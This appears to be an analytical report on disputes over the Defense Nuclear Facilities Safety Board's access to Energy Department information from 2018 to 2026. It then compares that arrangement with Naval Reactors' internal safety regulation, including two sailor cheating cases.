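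The Secretary may reject a recommendation, but must do so publicly. The Board first sends a draft, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment. The Board then publishes the final version, leaving out anything classified, and the Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it. After a rejection, the Board repeats or revises the recommendation. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and sends them to Congress. If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides instead.

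These limits make access to information unusually important to the Board. A regulator can shut a plant until the owner produces missing information, but the Board can only persuade, and it cannot make a persuasive case about a building it knows little about.

### "As the Board considers necessary"

When the Energy Department issued its order, the law required the Secretary to cooperate fully with the Board and provide "ready access to such facilities, personnel, and information as the Board considers necessary". The words "the Board considers" are central to the dispute. Without them, the Board would still have a right to whatever is necessary, but the department could claim that it decides what is necessary.

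Suppose a Board inspector asks for the fire calculations for an old plutonium building. By law, the department must hand them over if the Board thinks it needs them. If the department decides what the Board needs, an official can reply that the building is safe and the Board has no use for the calculations. The Board would then have to explain why they matter without having read them.

The law let the Secretary refuse information to a person who lacked a suitable clearance or access authorisation, or who did not need the information "in connection with the duties of such person", which is the need-to-know rule. Both grounds concern individuals, so if a fire engineer has no need to see a warhead's design, for example, the Board can send a weapons specialist instead. The law had no exceptions for draft documents, personal records or less dangerous buildings.

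It was weak on contractors, who run the sites and employ most of the workers. They have to give the Board only the access that their contracts require or that they agree to.

### Why the department wanted a new order

Until 2018 the department's staff dealt with the Board under a manual that the two agencies first developed together in 1996. The manual had faults. For instance, it stated that the Board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out a recommendation, a power the law does not give it. Officials began rewriting the manual several times from 2006 onwards but never finished. In a memorandum that year, the Secretary told staff never to confuse the Board's advice with authority.

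The directors of the national laboratories, where the department does much of its research, pressed for change in April 2017. They complained that the department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of all its operations, including research unrelated to national security, and that this slowed and complicated the work. A commission on the laboratories had found in 2015 that staff sometimes mistook the Board's informal observations for formal recommendations.

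These complaints were reasonable, but they were mostly about how the department reacted to the Board's advice. The department could have told the laboratories which recommendations applied to them and which remarks they could ignore, without changing what the Board was allowed to see.

The department instead made its dealings with the Board part of a wider campaign to cut regulation, and drafted a new order on its own. The Board formally asked for the draft in December 2017 but did not receive a copy until 26 April 2018. The department issued Order 140.1 on 14 May. Before then, the Board's chairman sent informal suggestions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, accepted some but rejected those on the two provisions that most narrowed the Board's work.

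### What the order changed

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. An accident could have significant consequences beyond the site in Hazard Category 1, across much of the site in Category 2, and only close to the accident in Category 3. Order 140.1 did not apply to facilities in Category 3 or below, so staff there had no instruction to cooperate with the Board, although the Board could ask for the information behind a low rating. The order also exempted any facility or activity that could not harm public health and safety. The law left the Board to judge which ones those were, but in practice the department would decide.

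The order defined public health and safety as that of "individuals located beyond the site boundaries", which excluded everyone working at the sites, the people an accident would reach first. *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1*, a set of DNFSB slides from October 2018, gives an example from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2012 the Board had warned about a possible fire in an old building there. More than 1,000 people routinely worked nearby, and the dose they would receive without protective measures was calculated at 27,000 rem. The usual legal limit for an American nuclear worker is 5 rem a year. The department removed combustible material and electrical equipment and installed a fire alarm. Under the new definition, the danger to those workers would have been outside the Board's remit.

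The Board's staff estimated that the order could limit the Board's oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities. The Board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The estimate came from one side of the dispute and gave every facility equal weight, although the 29% would presumably have included those most dangerous to people off site. It was also based on the restrictions the order allowed, which were greater than those the department went on to impose.

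Like the law, the order gave the Board "ready access" to facilities, staff and information, but it dropped the law's words "the Board considers" and allowed access only "as necessary to carry out its statutory responsibilities". Another clause let the department refuse requests that had no "reasonable relationship" to the Board's functions, which again left officials to judge what was relevant.

Order 140.1 allowed officials to withhold documents that the department had not yet approved for release, and to keep the Board out of meetings where staff were still working towards a decision. The old manual had a more sensible procedure for drafts. A manager asked for a draft would explain that it was unfinished and, if the Board still wanted it, hand it over with a note of its status.

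The order also let the department refuse to give the Board information if doing so would violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share records about individuals. Congress made no such exception in the law that founded the Board, which it passed 14 years after the Privacy Act. The department already had rules that let it lawfully give the Board workers' radiation records, so it had little need for this provision.

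### The department's defence

The Board held three public hearings on the order. At the first, in August 2018, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette said that "the buck stops squarely at our door" on safety. He read a prepared statement and left without taking the members' questions, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade publication. The following month Hamilton (2018), the Board's acting chairman, sent the Secretary a letter that listed objections and offered help revising the order if the department suspended it. All four sitting members had approved the letter, and because the law limits how many members can belong to one party, their agreement is hard to dismiss as partisan.

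Secretary Rick Perry disputed the objections in a letter that December (Department of Energy, 2018). He wrote that the law made the department responsible for safety and gave the Board no such authority. That was correct, but the Board had not claimed the authority to run the sites. The department could take full responsibility for its decisions and still let the Board, as an adviser, see the evidence behind them.

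Perry had a better argument about the meaning of "public". He pointed out that federal rules dating to 1960 distinguish between radiation exposure of "members of the public" and of "workers", and the 1988 law did not define "public". A department lawyer had already argued in 2012 that investigating workers' safety exceeded the Board's powers.

But the department had acted on the opposite view for decades. GAO found that 18 of the department's 24 annual reports on the Board between 1992 and 2015 mentioned the Board's role in protecting workers. The department had also accepted at least seven recommendations on worker safety without questioning the Board's right to make them. An agency may change its interpretation of a law if it gives a reasoned explanation, but GAO found that the department had not given one. After the department issued the order, its lawyers drafted an opinion that "public"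 excluded workers. The draft did not explain why the department had changed its view, and the lawyers still had not finished it in August 2020.

Perry replied that the department consistently gave drafts to the Board once the department had reached a position. By then the Board's advice is much less useful. Hamilton noted that Congress had asked the Board to give its views on new facilities early, so that the department could consider them before deciding. Changing the design of a plutonium building is far cheaper before it is built.

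The department's broadest defence, made by Assistant Secretary Ann White at the second hearing in November 2018, was that the order instructed only the department's own staff and so could not limit the Board's access. Hamilton partly agreed. He told a House committee in April 2019 that he saw very little direct risk to access, because the department's orders did not bind the Board. But he worried that the Board might have to subpoena what staff had previously handed over, which would slow its work. White was right that an internal order cannot repeal a law, but the Board gets its information from the department's staff and contractors, who are likely to follow the order.

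### What happened at the sites

The clearest loss of access came at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Groups of experts study whether the procedures for this work are safe. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations, and discuss any weaknesses before writing a report. The Board's staff had observed these studies since the 1990s, and were sitting in on the discussions by 2005 at the latest. In May 2018 the NNSA told the staff they could no longer attend the discussions.

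The NNSA argued that the experts needed to speak freely, and said that its own senior leaders stayed away for the same reason. It offered to brief the Board after each discussion. The Board answered that it could not independently analyse a discussion it knew only from other people's accounts. The concern about candour is serious, because an expert with a half-formed doubt may keep quiet in front of outsiders. But the Board's staff had been listening for at least 13 years, so if their presence had been silencing people, the NNSA should have been able to give examples.

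Elsewhere the order mostly caused delay and confusion. At Savannah River, the NNSA's office required five senior managers to review each document before it went to the Board's headquarters, while the department's environmental clean-up office let contractors answer directly. Between January 2017 and July 2020, the clean-up office handled about 3,700 of the Board's requests and the NNSA's office about 550, yet typical response times grew more at the NNSA's office. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the clean-up office slowed the process by sending every document through a single approver.

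The Board wrote to the Secretary about five overdue requests at Los Alamos in January 2020 and ten at Savannah River in May. The offices produced most or all of the material soon afterwards. The speed suggests that cumbersome procedure caused the delays, since officials who objected to releasing the documents would have taken longer to give way.

Some contractors no longer knew whether they could talk to the Board's inspectors without a government official in the room, while others carried on as before. One contractor at the Hanford Site in Washington State was still using the old manual in January 2020 because nobody had added the order to its contract. An official at Savannah River had heard mixed messages from headquarters and planned to keep discussing workers' safety with the Board.

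The department could fairly say it had not cut off the Board's access to information. It gave the Board more than 4,000 documents between May 2018 and June 2020, and the Board reported only one outright refusal for the second half of 2019, the one at Pantex. The order restricted the Board less in practice than its text allowed, partly because staff applied it unevenly, but a more determined Secretary could have used every provision.

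### How Congress repaired the law

Congress first told the department to seek comments on the order from the Board and the public and report back. Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* (2018) describes these instructions, which accompanied the department's budget for fiscal 2019. The department kept the order, so in December 2019 Congress rewrote the Board's founding law in the defence act for fiscal 2020, responding to the order almost line by line. The current wording on access is in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*.

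| The order of May 2018 | The amendment of December 2019 |
|---|---|
| Exempted facilities in Hazard Category 3 and below | The Board has access "without regard to the hazard or risk category" |
| Counted only people beyond the site boundary as the public | The Board's mission includes the safety of "employees and contractors" |
| Dropped the words "the Board considers" | The law keeps those words, and "prompt and unfettered access" replaces "ready access" |
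| Let officials withhold drafts and close meetings | The Board may not publish "deliberative process information", which implies that it may receive it |
| Added refusals for personal records and for requests officials thought unrelated to the Board's work | The Secretary may refuse information "only" on the two original grounds |

The amendment also made refusals harder to hide. If the Secretary refuses a written request for information from the Board, the refusal must also be in writing. Every six months the Board and the Secretary each send Congress a list of the refusals, and the Secretary has to explain them.

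Congress's amendment protected drafts but did not mention meetings. In April 2020, four months after the amendment, an NNSA official cited Order 140.1 to keep one of the Board's inspectors out of another discussion at Pantex. The department had not yet withdrawn the order, and its staff were still following it, which is hard to reconcile with White's claim that it could not limit the Board's access. After the Board complained, the NNSA let the Board's staff attend on a trial basis, only as observers, but kept the right to close a discussion to outsiders if the head of the expert group asked.

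The department replaced the order on 15 June 2020 with Order 140.1A, which removed the provisions that conflicted with the law. Congress had told the department to work with the Board on the Board's objections, but the department again wrote the text alone and then sent the Board a draft. The Board's chairman replied that the new wording would "satisfactorily resolve the statutory concerns". The new order still exempts Naval Reactors, which the Board's founding law also exempts.

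### What the repair left open

In October 2020 GAO concluded that the original order had conflicted with the law on four points: who decides on access, drafts, lower-hazard facilities and personal records. The order had also broken with long practice on workers' safety and the meetings at Pantex. This vindicated the Board, but the department had already withdrawn the order, so GAO's warnings about the problems that remained were more useful.

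They were most concerned about the second ground for refusal. Under the amended law, the Board decides what information it needs, but the Secretary may still refuse any person who does not need it for their duties. A Secretary who found that nobody on the Board's staff needed a document could keep it from the whole Board. The Board told its staff in March 2020 that the clause applied only to individuals and could not justify refusing the agency as a whole. Some of the department's lawyers suggested to GAO that the clause allowed refusals beyond the ordinary need-to-know rule, but did not explain what those might be, and the department had no written interpretation of the clause.

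The Board's reading makes more sense, because the other reading would let the Secretary overrule what "the Board considers necessary" by refusing its employees one at a time. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a Secretary who refuses one member of the Board's staff to accept another with the right clearance and duties.

GAO also found that neither version of the order provided a substitute for the manual's procedures for everyday cooperation. Under the manual, the department had consulted the Board's staff while planning how to carry out a recommendation. In 2019 it planned its response to a recommendation on safety at Pantex without consulting them. The Board found the plan inadequate, repeated its recommendation and held a public meeting, and the department had to start again. The two staffs talked regularly during the second attempt, and the Board was satisfied with the result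 in September 2020.

GAO recommended that the two agencies write an agreement covering the disputed clause and their regular dealings, and both accepted. The department also accepted GAO's recommendation to standardise how its sites answered requests, but declined its recommendation to train staff better on the new order.

The agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 February 2022. According to Exchange Monitor's *Deal Makes Clear DOE to Fully Cooperate with DNFSB Fact Finding*, it commits the department to cooperate fully and to restrict access only in limited cases, such as when a Board staff member lacks a suitable clearance. That June, career staff from both agencies completed the Department of Energy and DNFSB's *Supplementary Agreement for Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), which covers practical matters including resident inspectors and access to information. Congress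 had already dealt with the text of the 2018 order, and the two documents addressed the remaining need for shared procedures.

Relations between the Board and the department had improved before they signed the memorandum. Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Didn't Say 'No' to DNFSB in 2021, MOU Still in Works* (2022) reported that the Board told Congress the department had refused none of its information requests in 2021. The amended law and a new administration probably did more to improve relations than the memorandum, which works only while both agencies want it to, and by 2026 they were in dispute again.

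## What an overseer can do when access is refused

By 2026 the DNFSB had about as strong a legal right to information as an overseer could hope for, but the Energy Department was refusing its requests anyway. A right of access establishes what an overseer may see, but when access is refused there must also be a remedy, which is something the overseer or somebody else can do to get the information.

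The founding law of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which the Board reprints, lets it set reporting requirements that "shall be binding upon the Secretary" of Energy, but includes no penalty for ignoring them.

### The remedies and who holds them

| Remedy | Who holds it | What slows or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Congressional committees, the Board, and inspectors general (but not against federal agencies) | The holder has to go to court if the recipient refuses |
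| Condition on funding | Congress as a whole | It needs both houses and normally the President's signature, and often lasts only one fiscal year |
| Delaying a nomination | Any senator | The majority can vote anyway, and the President may not care about the post |
| Reporting the refusal | The Board and inspectors general, to Congress | Congress need not do anything |
| Publicity | Anyone free to speak | Secrecy limits what they can reveal, and the public may not be interested |
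| Lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim of their own | It can take years, and judges defer to agencies on secrecy |

A subpoena can work quickly when the recipient gives in. In 2019 the intelligence committees got the whistleblower's complaint about Ukraine within weeks, after a subpoena and a public dispute. But the House Judiciary Committee, which subpoenaed President Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in 2019, did not hear his testimony until 2021. The Board can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. A judge might hesitate, though, to settle a dispute between two executive branch agencies.

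Conditions on funding are powerful but slow. Congress needed two spending bans and then a new law to secure the Justice Department inspector general's access to FBI records. That took until 2016, six years after the FBI began withholding them. The committees that control funding can sometimes get results with an instruction alone. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the 2022 agreement between the Board and the Department of Energy came partly from a 2020 instruction by the House Appropriations Committee.

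A senator who delays a nomination can offer to stop in exchange for documents. This works only if the President wants the nominee confirmed, and the delay burdens the majority less now that the Senate approves some nominees in batches.

Reporting a refusal or publicising it are the easiest remedies for an overseer to use because they need nobody's permission, but they depend on somebody else taking up the matter. The Board's technical director listed four unanswered requests at its August 2018 hearing on Order 140.1. According to Scientific American, the Board needed an answer to one of them to check a worker's safety complaint at Los Alamos. Congress amended the law 16 months after the hearing.

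### The memorandum of 10 March 2026

The new dispute began in October 2025, as a growing number of the Board's requests to NNSA sites went unmet. On 10 March 2026 two senior officials, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent site managers written instructions on dealing with the Board. The DNFSB (2026) attached the full text of the instructions to a letter of protest to the Secretary on 29 April.

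McConnell and Sosson told staff to go on cooperating with requests that fell within the Board's authority. If a request might fall outside it, or if staff were unsure, they were to do three things:

1. Provide no information and commit no staff or resources.
2. Tell the Board's representative that the department had to review the request internally.
3. Send the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers for a decision.

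The memorandum also barred staff from giving the Board draft safety standards or "executive deliberative information", which covers discussions before a decision. It overrode any existing department orders that gave the Board more access, until the department could rewrite them.

The two officials had reasons for this. Site offices had complained that staff of the Board, which can advise but not direct operations, sometimes sought access beyond what the law allowed. Some buildings at the sites have nothing to do with defence nuclear work, and the law excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. The President and the Secretary also have executive privilege, and they may find it harder to get frank advice if drafts circulate outside the department.

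Most of this is correct, but McConnell and Sosson described no case in which the Board's staff had overstepped. And an advisory body does not direct anyone's operations by asking to read a report.

Patricia Lee, by then the Board's only member, answered the memorandum on four points in the April letter:

- **Jurisdiction.** The Secretary may refuse individuals who lack a clearance or a need-to-know, but may not overrule the Board's judgement of what it needs.
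- **Drafts.** The amendment of December 2019 confirmed that the Board may see deliberative information, and the department had accepted this in its own current order.
- **Weapons.** The memorandum cited the exclusion for atomic weapons but left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board any information on them that it needs for its work.
- **Delay.** Telling staff to hold back whenever they are in doubt conflicts with the Board's right to "prompt and unfettered access".

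Lee was plainly right about drafts and about the missing sentence, but the question of jurisdiction is harder. The Board decides what it needs to carry out its responsibilities, but Congress set those responsibilities, and the Board cannot expand them by asking for more. Somebody has to settle disagreements between the two agencies about whether a building is a defence nuclear facility. Under the memorandum, the department's own lawyers do this, and the Board goes without the information while it waits. The Board's acting general counsel sent those lawyers objections on 18 March and asked for a meeting. Six weeks later, they had not responded to the objections or arranged a meeting.

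### Twelve unmet requests

Lee's letter listed twelve requests from the Board's staff that the department had not met. One was about the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use when they assemble, take apart or refurbish nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. Workers also rely on the testers to check that some of a weapon's safety components work.

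The Board's staff asked NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories for 33 documents to review whether the testers were safe. The NNSA held two sets of meetings with them in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the date on the memorandum, it "paused" its help while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. The pause is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the Board has long overseen weapons assembly at Pantex and the plant's own safety case relies on the testers.

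In January, without notice, the NNSA's field office at the Nevada National Security Site stopped sending the Board's staff its fortnightly safety and engineering reports. It resumed after they complained, but blacked out whatever it considered unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. The staff objected that these deletions could hide important safety information, and they had no way to check. In February, again without notice, the office cut off their access to its databases, which they had used to follow what was happening at the site. They asked on 11 March to have it restored and were told that their request was under review.

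The Nevada office cut off both before the memorandum existed, so it cannot have started the trend, though officials later cited the memorandum as a reason for refusing access.

Some access continued. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) records that staff from the Board and its inspector general met the field office's chief lawyer on 16 April to discuss the denials. Later that month, the Board's staff spent two days with the field office and its contractor discussing whether a building for assembling nuclear devices met earthquake standards.

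### What the half-yearly reports count

Every six months the Board sends Congress a list of refusals, which provides regular figures that are rare in the oversight of secret programmes. *Denials of Information* (Summers, 2025) reported no denials for the first half of 2025. *Report to Congress* (Lee, 2026) again listed no formal denials for the second half, but described five matters on which the department was late or had not replied. According to *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (Exchange Monitor, 2026), the Board reported eight explicit denials for the first half of 2026 and called its difficulties over access "the most significant in its history".

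The eight refusals are a tiny share of the Board's requests, which exceeded a thousand a year at the Savannah River Site alone before mid-2020. But some of the refusals ended access that the staff had held for years, and losing a regular meeting or report can hinder oversight more than losing one document.

The zero for late 2025 is more misleading. For five months the Board's staff tried to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. NNSA leaders were considering exempting the laboratory from requirements that included automatic fire suppression, although the agency's own expert analysis had found an exemption was not technically justifiable. The NNSA neither denied nor answered the staff's request, and conditionally approved the exemption in the meantime.

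The count omits silence and delay because the law requires it to include only requests that the Secretary has denied. The 2019 amendment may even have made silence more attractive, because the department has to put a formal refusal in writing and explain it to Congress, while an official who never replies has nothing to explain. A pause, like the one at Pantex, has a similar advantage.

Congress could close this gap by treating a request as denied if the department has not met it within, say, 30 days. The department would then have to explain its delays as well as its refusals. Some delays would have innocent explanations, such as a large request or a shortage of staff. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, already lets people sue when an agency misses its deadline.

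### One member out of five

The Board lost its quorum of three on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. That left Lee and Thomas Summers, who became acting chair. Summers's term ended that October, and Lee has been the only member since.

Congress allowed the chair to exercise the Board's powers for up to a year without a quorum, but the chair needs another member's agreement to make a recommendation or open an investigation. Summers could have done either with Lee's support. After he left, Lee had no colleague to agree with her, and the year ran out at the end of January 2026. The Board therefore lost its best means of getting a public answer, because the Secretary must publicly accept or reject a formal recommendation. The Board issued its last recommendation in January 2024.

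The Board's subpoena power is also in doubt. Only the chair, or a member the chair has designated, may sign a subpoena, and Lee signs her letters as "Board Member". Before Summers left, the Board told the Secretary that Summers would delegate certain powers, but named only the power to issue reporting requirements (DNFSB, 2025). In April 2026 Lee warned the department that she would report its refusals to Congress, but she did not mention a subpoena.

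A well-meant reform helped to empty the Board. Reviewers found in 2018 that feuding members had made it dysfunctional. Congress responded in the same defence act that strengthened the Board's access, barring members from staying on after their terms unless the Board would otherwise lose its quorum. With only two members, the Board already lacked a quorum, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to leave when his term ended.

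Within 180 days of a term's end, the President must nominate a replacement or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but here too the law sets no penalty. Malone writes in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the White House said in 2025, before that autumn's government shutdown, that it was interviewing candidates. The Board also lacked a quorum for nine months from October 2023, under President Biden, and has not had all five members since 2017. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year to be confirmed, so even a prompt nomination might not help for some time.

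In 2025 department officials told GAO that the Board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. Some officials have since used the vacancies as a reason not to answer the Board. That argument has some force against reporting requirements issued after the emergency year ended, because it is unclear who can still issue them, but it does not apply to older requirements. For example, the department missed a report due in January 2026 on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions, which the Board had required every year since 2022, when it had a quorum. The Secretary's duty to give the Board access also does not depend on how many members it has.

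It is uncertain how much harm the vacancies have done. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone in 2025 that her office had seen no evidence of safety getting worse without a quorum, but thought it rational to worry about what would happen once the Board could no longer make recommendations. The sharpest restrictions on the Board's access came after that.

### Where the dispute stood at the end of 2026

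The Board gave the department 30 days to answer its April letter. In July the Board told Congress that the NNSA was still blocking the review of the Pantex testers, and that many draft safety rules had not reached it. Publicity came slowly, with a press release from the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, drawing attention to the letter in June (*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access*, 2026) and the *Seattle Times* reporting on the dispute in August.

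The department was still denying requests in November, and the White House had not nominated enough members to restore the Board, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Later that month, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board was still excluded from information about the Nevada site.

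Congress could still step in by attaching a condition to the department's budget, though President Trump could veto the bill. Patty Murray, a Democratic senator from Washington State, will be well placed to seek such a condition, because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the department and her party takes control of the Senate in January. SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) records her telling the *Seattle Times* that workers "deserve unobstructed safety oversight".

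## Naval Reactors: a regulator inside the operating organisation

Naval Reactors both designs and regulates the reactors in American warships. It mostly asks its own staff and contractors for information, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has to ask another organisation. Naval Reactors is exempt from the DNFSB's oversight, but the Board invited it to a public hearing in September 2003 to explain how it oversees safety (DNFSB, 2003).

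### One director in two departments

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for 34 years, with one post in the Navy and another in the civilian agency responsible for atomic energy. On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve this structure. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2023), has four main provisions:

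- One person directs both the Navy's part of the programme and the Energy Department's.
- The director must have technical experience of naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years. The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree.
- The director is responsible for the reactors from research and design, through operation and repair, to disposal.
- The director sets and enforces the safety standards that protect workers, crews and the public.

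A President can normally cancel a predecessor's executive order. In 1984 Congress provided that this one would stay in force "until changed by law", so abolishing the arrangement would now take an Act of Congress.

The director's eight-year term is long enough for many of his mistakes to come to light while he is still in charge. It also gives him some protection from a Secretary who wants a ship finished sooner, but less from a President, who can give orders to both Secretaries.

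### How information reaches headquarters

Fleet commanders are in charge of the ships, shipyards build and repair them, and contractors run the programme's two design laboratories. Naval Reactors oversees all this work, and in 2003 it had 380 people at headquarters and about 240 in field offices to do so (NASA, 2003).

If a shipyard worker skips a step in a written procedure while repairing a reactor's piping, a Naval Reactors representative may see it, because the field office makes unannounced checks on all three daily shifts. She can stop the job if it is unsafe. Otherwise she files a report, and the manager has a week to explain how he will correct the problem. Her office reports to the director of Naval Reactors, so the shipyard's managers cannot keep the problem private. Field offices also inspect the laboratories and the prototypes, which are land-based reactors used to test designs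 and train crews.

The heads of these offices write to the director every two weeks and speak to him privately at least as often. The captain of each nuclear-powered ship also writes to him every three months while the ship is operating and every month while it is under repair.

A separate board of four to seven people examines each crew once a year. Over two or three days it gives the whole engineering department a written test, reads its records, interviews some of its members and watches them deal with simulated emergencies. It can find a crew unfit to operate its reactor. The board reports to the ship's superiors in the fleet and to Naval Reactors at the same time, so neither can hide a bad result from the other.

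Disputes over access are rare under this system. The people asking for information already have the clearances, because their own jobs require them. The laboratories work only for the programme, under the director's direct supervision. A laboratory manager who told Naval Reactors that its request was under legal review, as an official at Pantex could tell the DNFSB, would be refusing his own boss.

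The director's independence is limited because he is responsible for both the schedule and the safety rules. If he learns that a new reactor is behind schedule and that one of its parts is doubtful, he has to choose between delay and risk. He can judge a captain or a shipyard fairly impartially, since he did not do their work, but he is much less impartial about his own organisation's designs.

Some internal checks reduce this problem. A reactor safety section at headquarters has an equal voice in decisions about design and operation, and every technical group concerned must agree to major decisions. Each laboratory has safety committees whose members do not work on the projects they review. But the committees can only comment, and if the engineers disagree with them, the laboratory's general manager decides.

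### The official record

At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear-powered submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three moored training ships. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), the programme's ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. NASA reported in 2003 that the programme had never had a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, but the programme does not count either loss as a reactor accident.

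*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives the most detailed current figures. The combined dose for everyone the programme monitored in 2025 was 340 rem, about 2% of the total in the peak year of 1966, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, and the legal limit is 5. The programme has never had an incident in which one person received 10 rem, the level at which the Energy Department appoints an accident investigation board.

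The environmental figures are just as good. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore each year since 1971. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water a single submarine displaces.

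All these authors work for the programme, and its director approved both reports. The figures may still be accurate, but the programme decides what to count. For example, it has repeatedly widened its definition of a "radiological incident" to include smaller mistakes. This is a sensible way to keep staff alert, but the definition keeps changing, so nobody can measure progress by counting incidents, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

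The treatment of veterans' compensation claims is more questionable. Since 2023 the programme has left new claims out of its main table, on the grounds that the Department of Veterans Affairs was accepting them without medical or scientific justification. The table shows only 73 successful claims since the programme began, but according to a footnote, the department accepted 128 in 2025 alone. The Navy did publish the numbers, and it may well be right about the science, because 89% of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. But an outside regulator probably wouldn't let an operator decide which successful claims against it belonged in the main count.

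### NASA's study, before and after *Columbia*

NASA began comparing its human spaceflight programme with the Navy's submarine programme in August 2002, when there had been no recent disaster. Its first report, NASA (2002), covered submarine safety in general. On 30 January 2003 the study team held its first detailed meeting with Naval Reactors. Two days later the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, and NASA suspended the study until April.

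In May, 15 senior NASA managers joined the team at a Naval Reactors seminar on the loss of an earlier shuttle, *Challenger*, in 1986. It was the 143rd time Naval Reactors had run the session. Since 1996 it had used the accident to teach more than 5,000 of its own people that managers should seek out minority opinions.

The second report, in July 2003, strongly praised Naval Reactors. NASA found that the organisation did not need a separate safety office because it made every engineer personally responsible for safety. Managers had to question a proposal even when nobody objected to it. Senior officials who set a rule also joined the teams that checked whether people were following it. NASA contrasted this with audits by someone holding a checklist.

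NASA listed options for its own programme without concluding that it should copy all this. The options included stronger independent safety organisations with a bigger role in critical decisions, which was a reasonable response to *Columbia*. Making every engineer responsible for safety works only if managers listen when an engineer objects, and an agency that had lost two shuttles could not assume they would. When Naval Reactors' director testified to Congress that October, he also suggested that NASA might adopt some of his organisation's practices but did not prescribe a solution (Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*).

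The study is good evidence of how Naval Reactors is supposed to work but weaker evidence of how often the system fails, because NASA learned about the system largely through meetings with Naval Reactors, and one of the programme's senior officials helped to write and check the description.

### Two cases of cheating

In October 2007 the Navy disclosed that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped required checks on their reactor and faked the records. Deseret News' *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records* (2007) reported that investigators at first thought the crew had missed daily checks for about a month. The Navy later found that crew members had been falsifying weekly tests of the reactor's cooling water since at least November 2006. Water with the wrong chemistry can corrode a reactor's parts, though inspectors found no damage to the core. According to Fox News' *11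 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating*, the Navy disciplined 11 people, some of whom had also cheated in exams, and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer.

Other members of the *Hampton*'s squadron discovered the missing checks during a routine examination, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. The Navy's own oversight therefore caught the falsification, but only after it had gone on for most of a year.

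The second case lasted much longer. At a training site in Charleston, South Carolina, sailors who wanted to become instructors had to pass a written exam. A file of past papers and answers went missing, probably between 2004 and 2006, and sailors shared it for at least seven years, partly through personal email (Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*).

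A sailor's report, rather than an audit, exposed the cheating. Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014) reported that a senior enlisted sailor at the site recognised that it was wrong and told his superiors on 3 February 2014. The head of the Navy announced it at a press conference the next day with Admiral John Richardson, the director of Naval Reactors. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and another ten were under criminal investigation, according to PBS's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014).

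In both cases, people faked the evidence that auditors rely on. An inspector reading a logbook can spot a missing entry much more easily than an invented one, and good exam results give nobody a reason to investigate. An outside regulator might have missed the cheating too, since it would have read the same logbooks and exam results. The cases are poor evidence that outside regulation would have worked better, but they show that collusion can occur despite many audits.

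The response to the cheating at Charleston is more relevant to independence. Richardson himself cleared 32 sailors whom the investigators had implicated, according to CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests*. He also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams, and said the officer's failings were not serious enough to deserve punishment. These decisions may have been fair, but Richardson was deciding how far up the ranks the blame should go for cheating in a training programme he was responsible for.

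### Whether internal regulation deserves the credit

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that Naval Reactors' inspectors understand the machinery better than almost any outsider could. A Naval Reactors representative can also stop dangerous work the same day, whereas the DNFSB may wait months for a document and can then only give advice. Secrecy causes few problems, because oversight adds hardly anyone to the number of people who know how the reactors work.

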